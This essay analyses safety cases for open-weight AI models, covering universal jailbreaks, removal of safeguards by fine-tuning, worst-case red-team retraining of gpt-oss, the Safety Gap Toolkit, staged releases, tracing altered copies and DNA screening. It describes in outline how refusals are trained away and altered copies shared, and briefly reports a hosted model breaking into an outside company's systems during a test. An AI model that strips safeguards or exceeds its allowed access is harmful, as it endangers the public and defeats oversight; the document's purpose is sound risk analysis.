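After release, someone may still find a universal jailbreak, which works on any request. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Risk rose gradually because each attempt at misuse takes weeks or months, and it passed the threshold after three months. The imaginary developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month, by restricting access to the assistant if nothing else works.

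The three-month figure depends on the example's settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the example a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The argument also works poorly for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. But a developer can still use it to work out what to measure and how quickly to react.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest hosted model before its release on November 17, 2026. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. A developer of open weights could also have fixed this flaw before release, but if SecureBio had found it after release, the developer could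 not have fixed it in existing copies.

### Which premises fail for open weights

| Premise | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around the safeguards takes each attacker a long time | Red-team tests can support this | Fails once someone shares an altered copy |
| The developer finds and bans suspicious users | Yes, though some will return | Fails, because there are no accounts |
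| The developer notices new weaknesses | From its own records and outside reports | Only from outside reports and its own tests |
| The developer repairs weaknesses in time | Yes, for every user at once | Fails for copies already made |
| The safeguards stay in place | The developer controls them | Fails, because users can remove them |

Clymer and colleagues support the last premise partly by judging that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement is reasonable for a hosted model, the only kind their example covers, but false for open weights, since people have already published thousands of altered models.

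Every attacker using a hosted model has to get around the safeguards, and may have to do it again after each update. Someone with an altered copy avoids that delay, so the novice in the example would fall back from 80 days to about 20. A developer can publish a corrected version, and many honest users will install it, but an attacker has good reason to keep the flawed one.

In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk eventually levelled off after the safeguards failed. A hosted provider can act before risk reaches that level, but the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that risk will reach it, and show before release that this would be acceptable.

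### One failure shared by everyone

Suppose 100 people ask a hosted model for dangerous help, and its safeguards have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. On average, 10 people will get help, though the actual number will usually be between 4 and 16.

Now suppose the same 100 people want help from a downloadable model, and there is a 95% chance that someone removes its safeguard and shares the altered copy with all of them. The expected number who get help is 95, but the actual number is either 100 or zero.

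The chance of removal can reach 95% even when each attempt is likely to fail, because only one person has to succeed. If 58 people try independently, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. To match the hosted model's average of 10, the downloadable model's safeguard would need a 90% chance of surviving everyone who ever attacks it.

The example assumes that each person tries the hosted model once, that one person's success doesn't help the others, and that everyone can find and run the altered copy. Changing these assumptions changes the result a lot.

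| Assumptions | Expected number helped, hosted | Expected number helped, downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 95 |
| Each person may try the hosted model ten times | 65 | 95 |
| The provider bans each person after three tries | 27 | 95 |
| A 20% chance of a jailbreak that works for everyone | 28 | 95 |
| The same, but the provider repairs it after 25 people have tried | 14.5 | 95 |
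| Only 30 people can find and run the altered copy | 10 | 28.5 |

Assuming that hosted failures are independent favors the provider. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A hosted model without bans or repairs may therefore be much less safe than the original example suggests.

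The example also counts the people who get help but leaves out how much that help is worth. If the downloadable model is only a tenth as useful to an attacker, helping 95 people with it does about as much harm as fully helping 9 or 10. So a developer who cannot keep the safeguards in place can still try to show that the model can give little dangerous help.

### Testing the most dangerous version

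Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using the company's own training methods.

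Researchers trained one version of the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They trained other versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and did not release any of them.

They compared the results with those from three open-weight models from other developers and from OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

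The biology-trained version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. It answered written questions well but fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

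After training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, the model scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field even after this training.

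Testing a retrained version of the model gives much better evidence than testing the model as released. On one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the human experts. A developer that tested only the released model could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

Still, the team could have missed something. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, although it involved outside evaluators. Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-team members have no financial interest in a model's release, and that is a good rule here too.

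AISI calls worst-case testing after hostile retraining a crucial step for open-weight releases, but few developers seem to have taken it. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

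AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used data filtering to justify an open release. A filtered model still needs the same tests.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Other developers can run a simpler version of these tests with free software from the research group FAR.AI. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference between a model's effective dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards.

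They estimate those capabilities by multiplying the share of harmful requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge. For example, a model that answers 85% of the test correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests scores 0.034. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, its score rises to about 0.808. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.774.

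Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, but versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

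The safety gap therefore grew with model size. Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 with safeguards in place, whatever their size, so a developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would have seen almost no sign of the growing danger.

Multiplying the two numbers gives only a rough measure. A model may do well on a multiple-choice test without being able to guide someone through a difficult project, so the score may overstate the danger. The study also covered only two model families with fairly ordinary safeguards. It shows that safeguards can hide a growing ability, but it cannot establish the size at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

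### The marginal-risk argument

A developer may not need to show that a model is harmless if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. The safety case then depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. This argument is strong when the new model nearly duplicates an old one, because withholding it would protect almost nobody.

OpenAI also used this argument for gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about the same as gpt-oss or higher. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They may have overstated the difference, because they didn't give the other open-weight models the same hostile training.

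How much risk an open-weight model appears to add depends on what the developer compares it with. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get by defeating the hosted model's safeguards. This comparison assumes the safeguards stop no one. If they stop some attackers, an open-weight model as capable as o3 adds more risk than the comparison suggests.

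Small increases can also add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously useful to a novice attacker at a score of 80, and the best open-weight model scores 60. Seven developers then release models, each 3 points better than the last. Each developer can say that its release adds little, but the seventh model scores 81. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release.

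This was already a practical concern in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. When models are this close to expert performance, a marginal-risk argument alone does not justify releasing one.

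### Barriers outside the model

A developer can also argue that an attacker would fail for reasons unrelated to the model. DNA suppliers might refuse an order, or a company might have fixed the software flaw that the attacker hoped to use. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, such barriers lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. If DNA screening halved the chance of success, it would halve the risk whether or not anyone had altered the model.

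*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the American developer Thinking Machines, partly takes this approach. It combines safety tests on the model with staged releases and support for defenders, so that others are better prepared when the weights come out.

The developer usually doesn't control these barriers. If it relies on DNA screening, it has to allow for the private buyers whom the new US rules leave out. It also has to avoid counting the same protection twice, since the estimated number of successful attacks may already reflect suppliers' current screening.

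Releasing a model can strengthen some barriers. A hospital's security team could run an open-weight model on its own network to look for flaws without sending confidential data outside. But attackers get the model on the same day, and a small hospital may take months to fix the flaws it finds. The developer would need evidence that defenders will benefit sooner or more than attackers, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this yet.

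### The November 2026 framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) combines all three kinds of evidence. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM open-weight models.

Under the framework, developers should consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could make it do, and how well society could cope. Because a developer cannot control a model after releasing its weights, the framework sets a stricter limit on dangerous capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

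Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Restrict or stage access |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The framework's most useful rule is that the green zone's condition also covers altered versions of a model. A developer could not meet that condition by showing that the original model refuses harmful requests. Nobody can reverse a release, so if a released model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework relies on measures outside the model.

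The weak point is how developers choose a zone. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each consideration, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. A company that wants to publish its model would have a reason to choose green. Outside reviewers could reduce this problem, especially if they had full access to the model and could retrain it.

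The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. This saves small developers a lot of work, but it could be a mistake when the best models are improving quickly, because a model far behind them may still be able to help a novice do serious harm. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases, so an absolute limit should take priority over the comparison with closed models.

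### Why the evidence expires

A published model's weights stay the same, but people can get more out of them as training methods, data and tools improve. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from general weaknesses. It managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems. Wallace and colleagues did not try splitting a task among several AI agents, which they note had improved other researchers' results.

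Assumptions about what AI in general can do go out of date too. In the 2025 tests, even the best models were much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. After that, a developer could no longer assume that AI couldn't do this kind of work. The finding doesn't mean that gpt-oss itself had become more dangerous, because the tests were different and the newer models were stronger.

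A marginal-risk argument can get stronger over time, because few attackers would bother to improve an old model once a better open-weight one is available. Evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities therefore matters most while that model is among the best people can download. Barriers outside the model can become stronger or weaker, for example if a government tightens its DNA screening rules or a screening service closes.

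Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any important change to a model's training, design, tools or release method. This is good practice for the next version, but if a published model fails a new test, the developer can only stop offering it, warn defenders and be more careful next time.

The original tests therefore need a wide safety margin. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper must forecast risk only one month ahead, because it can restrict access after that. But the developer of an open-weight model must forecast risk for as long as anyone might find the model useful.

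## What can be done before a model is released and outside the model afterwards?

Before release, a developer can keep a model's weights private, limit access to vetted users, or publish in stages. Once anyone can download the weights, governments and companies can still take action against websites that host copies and people who commit crimes with the model, and they can restrict the materials an attack needs. These later controls miss many users, so the decision to release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

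### Releasing a model in stages

A developer with a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could give access first to a few outside testers, then to vetted security teams, and then to the public through a hosted service, before deciding whether to publish the weights. At each stage the developer can watch how people use the model and change its plans.

Anthropic has used vetted access for its Claude Mythos preview, which in April 2026 found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company has since expanded Project Glasswing, the model's early-access programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Security teams with early access can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

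A developer can also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer would usually not restrict the customers' training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still cancel the release.

A hosted stage is useful only if it lasts long enough for problems to come out and the developer is willing to act on what it learns. Moonshot set a deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights when it launched the hosted version, before it could know how the public would use the model. On August 5, 2026, almost four weeks after offering its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 to the public, Meta disclosed that the model had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*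 (MacCarthy, 2026).

Some designs fall between hosting a model and publishing it. In a split deployment, the developer publishes most of a model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation, and keeps the rest on its own servers, so users can't run the whole model without the developer. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are only a few. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that accepts only questions the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that this works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

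| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer's staff | Change or delete the model | Outsiders can neither use it nor check it |
| Vetted access | Chosen organisations | Monitor use and withdraw access | The developer decides whom to trust |
| Public hosting | Anyone with an account | Monitor use and withdraw access | Users depend on the developer |
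| Split deployment | Anyone with hardware and a connection | Withdraw the missing layers | Slow, and others may rebuild the layers |
| Published weights | Anyone with hardware | Offer a newer version | Nobody can recall the copies |

### The arguments for restriction and openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue that developers should publish the most capable models only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Their reason is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. They acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened, but they think waiting for it would be a mistake because people may discover that a model is dangerous only after its release.

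Hosted models can be withdrawn quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). This would have been an excellent safeguard if the models had been dangerous, but it also gave any hospital or foreign government that relied on them a good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

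Supporters of openness also value the research it allows. Outsiders with the weights can study how a model works, test how it behaves when altered, and find flaws the developer missed. AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credits them with reducing market concentration. Many people who study the risks of open weights agree. Casper (2025) said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that the benefits of spreading power and enabling safety research were hard to overstate.

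The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they make AI cheaper (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models and Meta has published its own. Companies that sell access to hosted models, by contrast, would gain if their competitors could not publish weights.

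Analysts disagree about how open weights affect the concentration of power. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argues that open weights discourage investment in the best models and that a world dominated by them would end with the state providing AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that this view misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models so that tools for defence can spread widely.

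Much of this disagreement would disappear if people stopped treating open-weight models as a single group. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A small model that summarises letters has nearly all the benefits of openness with hardly any of the risks. The few models near the frontier are the difficult cases, because the same ability may be valuable to a security team and dangerous when others use it.

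### What one developer's restraint achieves

Withholding a dangerous model protects the public only until someone else publishes a comparable one. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because the industry has no common standard.

If every American developer had stopped publishing weights, the most capable downloadable model in early December 2026 would probably still have been China's K3.1 Pro. Just Security published an argument that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

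In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the US economy, often in ways that were hard to track. It concluded that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Congress could still limit which models American companies use, but that would do little to stop a criminal from downloading one.

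Withholding a model achieves more when its developer is clearly ahead of everyone who publishes, because it then delays public access by the three to ten months that open-weight models trail. The House committee also found that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, so keeping weights private only partly prevents others from obtaining a model's abilities. Even a few months are valuable if defenders use them, but withholding a model without helping anyone prepare mostly postpones the problem.

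Agreements between countries could make restraint last longer. MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, proposes that the United States and China cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The two governments already cooperate against online child abuse networks and scam centres. MacCarthy would also require any AI model sold in the American market to comply with US safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. This would have more influence on companies that want American customers than on those that only put a model file online.

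### The US review reportedly leaves out open weights

The US government set up a review of advanced models in 2026 but reportedly exempted open-weight ones. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1 for working with developers before they release their most advanced models. The order explicitly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains.

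Three people familiar with the White House plan to vet AI models said that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the review covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The government could access these models up to 30 days before release. An exempt open-weight model might still need a review later if its abilities improved sharply.

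These accounts rely on anonymous sources. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to outsiders.

A review before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot correct an open-weight model afterwards. Waiting for a leap in ability before reviewing these models is therefore risky, since the weights might already be public when the review starts. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because open-weight models trail the best hosted ones and a government with few testers may want to test the most capable models first. But governments can examine open-weight models in time, as CAISI and AISI did when they tested Kimi K3 before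 Moonshot's planned release.

MacCarthy wants the review to include open-weight models and blames their exclusion partly on a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Some people object that testing these models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but it understates how much easier safeguards are to remove when users have the weights. Reviewers should instead answer the objection by testing the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

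### What hosting sites can remove

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, which can delete a model or suspend the person who uploaded it. Hugging Face, the best known, had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. That November, Casper found about 7,000 models there that people had explicitly altered to remove their safeguards. These models were easy to find with the site's search box.

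Hugging Face had evidently not removed these models when Casper counted them. Casper and colleagues also report that hosting platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies. Users may upload thousands of new models in a day, and a model's label does not reliably show what it can do. Checking whether someone could easily make a model dangerous requires training it further, which would be expensive to do for every upload.

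A site would also have to decide what to forbid. A model that never refuses can have legitimate uses, such as security testing, and most such models are probably too weak to help much with a serious attack. The strongest candidates for removal are models made specifically for crime and altered copies of the most capable models. There are far fewer of these than 7,000, so staff could examine them more carefully.

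MacCarthy goes further and proposes a ban on models that fail a government safety review. Hosting sites and cloud companies would have to enforce it. The technology reporter Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments ban child abuse images even though illegal copies still circulate.

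A ban would probably work better against large models than small ones, because large models are more likely to need rented chips, and a company that rents out chips could refuse to run a banned model if it knew what its customer was running. Removing a small model from the main sites would make it harder for casual users to find, but anyone who already had a copy could keep it and pass it on.

### Tracing altered models

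When a site removes a model, somebody may upload a slightly changed copy under another name. Researchers are developing two ways to recognise such copies. One is a watermark in the weights, such as a faint pattern in the numbers or an unusual response that the developer can test for. The other is a statistical comparison of two models' weights to judge whether the models were trained independently.

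A developer can also put a different watermark in each copy. If it gave weights to 20 vetted laboratories and a copy appeared online, the watermark could show which laboratory the copy came from, unless someone had removed it. That would give the laboratories a strong reason to protect their copies.

Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compressing a model can make current watermarks undetectable. Comparing weights works poorly for models that combine several others and for models trained on another model's answers rather than built from its weights. Mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues. A false match might also lead a site to delete an innocent developer's work.

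AISI compares these tracing methods to fingerprinting, which is useful in criminal investigations even though criminals can wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to build them in. Tracing shows where a model came from but doesn't identify who is using it at home.

### Criminal law and the EU's ban on "nudification" apps

Laws against hacking or fraud apply whether a person uses a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. The June 2026 order directed the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing criminal laws (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Investigators don't need the attacker's conversation with the model if they can trace the attack itself.

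A developer's licence terms are a weaker substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Meta could not see this use or easily stop it.

On December 2, 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of real people into realistic nude images without their consent (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies differently to people who make the software and people who use it.

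| Person or company | What the ban prohibits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of an app intended for such images | Supplying the app in the EU | Developing the underlying technical ability |
| Maker of a general image system | Supplying it without adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result | Results that require significant technical modification |
| Business that uses AI | Using any system to create such images | Lawful uses and accidents |
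| Private person at home | Nothing, if the use is purely personal | Criminal law may still apply |

The last row follows from an exemption for people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity", in the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, states that authorities can still prosecute the same conduct under criminal law. So the ban mainly controls the supply of software, and other laws have to cover personal use.

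Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is enough to matter to a big company. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with €1 million in sales would pay at most €70,000. National authorities can also remove unsafe products from the EU market, and the rules apply to foreign companies that serve Europeans (Euronews (2026)), but an anonymous developer abroad may ignore both.

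The meaning of "significant technical modification" will matter a great deal for open-weight models. If a user can disable a safeguard with a few minutes of fine-tuning, a court might decide that the developer should have foreseen it, or that the fine-tuning counts as a significant modification and excuses the developer. The regulation requires developers to respond to reported misuse, but only with measures that are reasonable for the way they released the system. Since published weights cannot be recalled, that might mean fixing the next version and warning users.

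The ban should make these apps harder to find and stop some casual abuse, but it will do less to stop the worst offenders. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make child abuse images prefer open models because they work offline, where moderation is unlikely. The police may catch offenders who share the images or are reported by a victim, as with crimes that do not involve AI.

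Punishment is a much weaker safeguard against a pandemic. Threatening a long prison sentence may deter some people, but it doesn't limit the damage once someone has released a pathogen.

### Screening the materials a weapon needs

For biological weapons, a better opportunity to stop an attacker comes earlier, when they need physical materials. An AI model can explain a procedure, but the attacker still has to obtain the DNA, so AI companies have become interested in how other companies sell it.

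An open letter of June 3, 2026, asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA and of the equipment that makes them. Its supporters ranged from chief executives of major AI companies to AI sceptics, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which printed the text. Two think tanks, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

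The signatories noted that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed" but expected that lack of knowledge would hold attackers back less in the future. They also argued that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI and disrupts research less than most other safeguards.

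They also wanted companies to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check, including one that is apparent only across several orders. Knowing that orders can be traced might also deter people from misuse.

Benchtop synthesizers weaken the check these AI companies want to rely on, because a machine that works offline may leave no record outside the laboratory. The records the signatories want would therefore have to cover each job a machine does as well as its sale.

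The danger is greater when makers of AI models and makers of DNA synthesizers rely on each other's safeguards. An AI developer may argue that DNA screening will stop an attacker who has learned what to do. People who doubt the risk from synthesizers often argue that an attacker with DNA would lack the necessary skill. Both arguments may be right today, but they cannot both justify removing a barrier, because each assumes that the other barrier stays in place.

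Suppose a lack of knowledge stops 90% of would-be attackers, DNA screening independently stops 90%, and there are no other obstacles. Only 1% would succeed. An AI model that supplied the knowledge would alone raise that to 10%, as would a DNA synthesizer that let attackers avoid screening. Together, the two products would raise it to 100%, even though each company could truthfully say that its own product raised it only to 10%. Real attackers face other obstacles, so the actual figures would be much lower, but the combined effect could still be far larger than either company's tests suggest.

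A developer that relies on DNA screening in its safety case needs to repeat its assessment as benchtop DNA synthesizers spread, and has good reason to support binding screening rules.

### Preparing for attacks that get through

Preparedness works even when nobody knows who the attacker is or which model they used. If a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, criminals can no longer exploit that flaw against them, whether they use a hosted model, an altered copy or no AI at all. Defenders do not need to see anyone's requests to a model, so this approach avoids the main difficulty of local hardware.

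The June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and called for wider access to AI-based defensive tools for state and local authorities. These measures could help organisations that cannot afford large security teams. The order also provides for early access to the strongest models for trusted partners, which the government would help identify. Tom's Hardware expected criticism of this provision because it gives the government a say in who gets the models first.

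Giving defenders early access helps only if repairs reach the computers that need them. Suppose vetted defenders find a flaw six months before an open-weight model can find it. A large bank may install the fix within days, while a small hospital that takes eight months remains exposed for the last two months. People and money to install the fixes it already has would help that hospital more than finding more flaws would.

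Biological preparedness is slower and more expensive. But spending on vaccines and hospitals helps in any pandemic, as Gronvall argued, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes. Preparedness cannot replace efforts to keep dangerous DNA from people who would misuse it, because a vaccine for a new pathogen takes time to develop and distribute, and people may die in the meantime.

Screening can also hinder preparedness. The signatories of the open letter credited online DNA ordering with speeding up vaccine development, and a laboratory responding to an outbreak will need sequences from the pathogen that screening is meant to catch. Governments could verify such laboratories and arrange their exemptions in advance, so that paperwork doesn't delay them in the first days of an outbreak.
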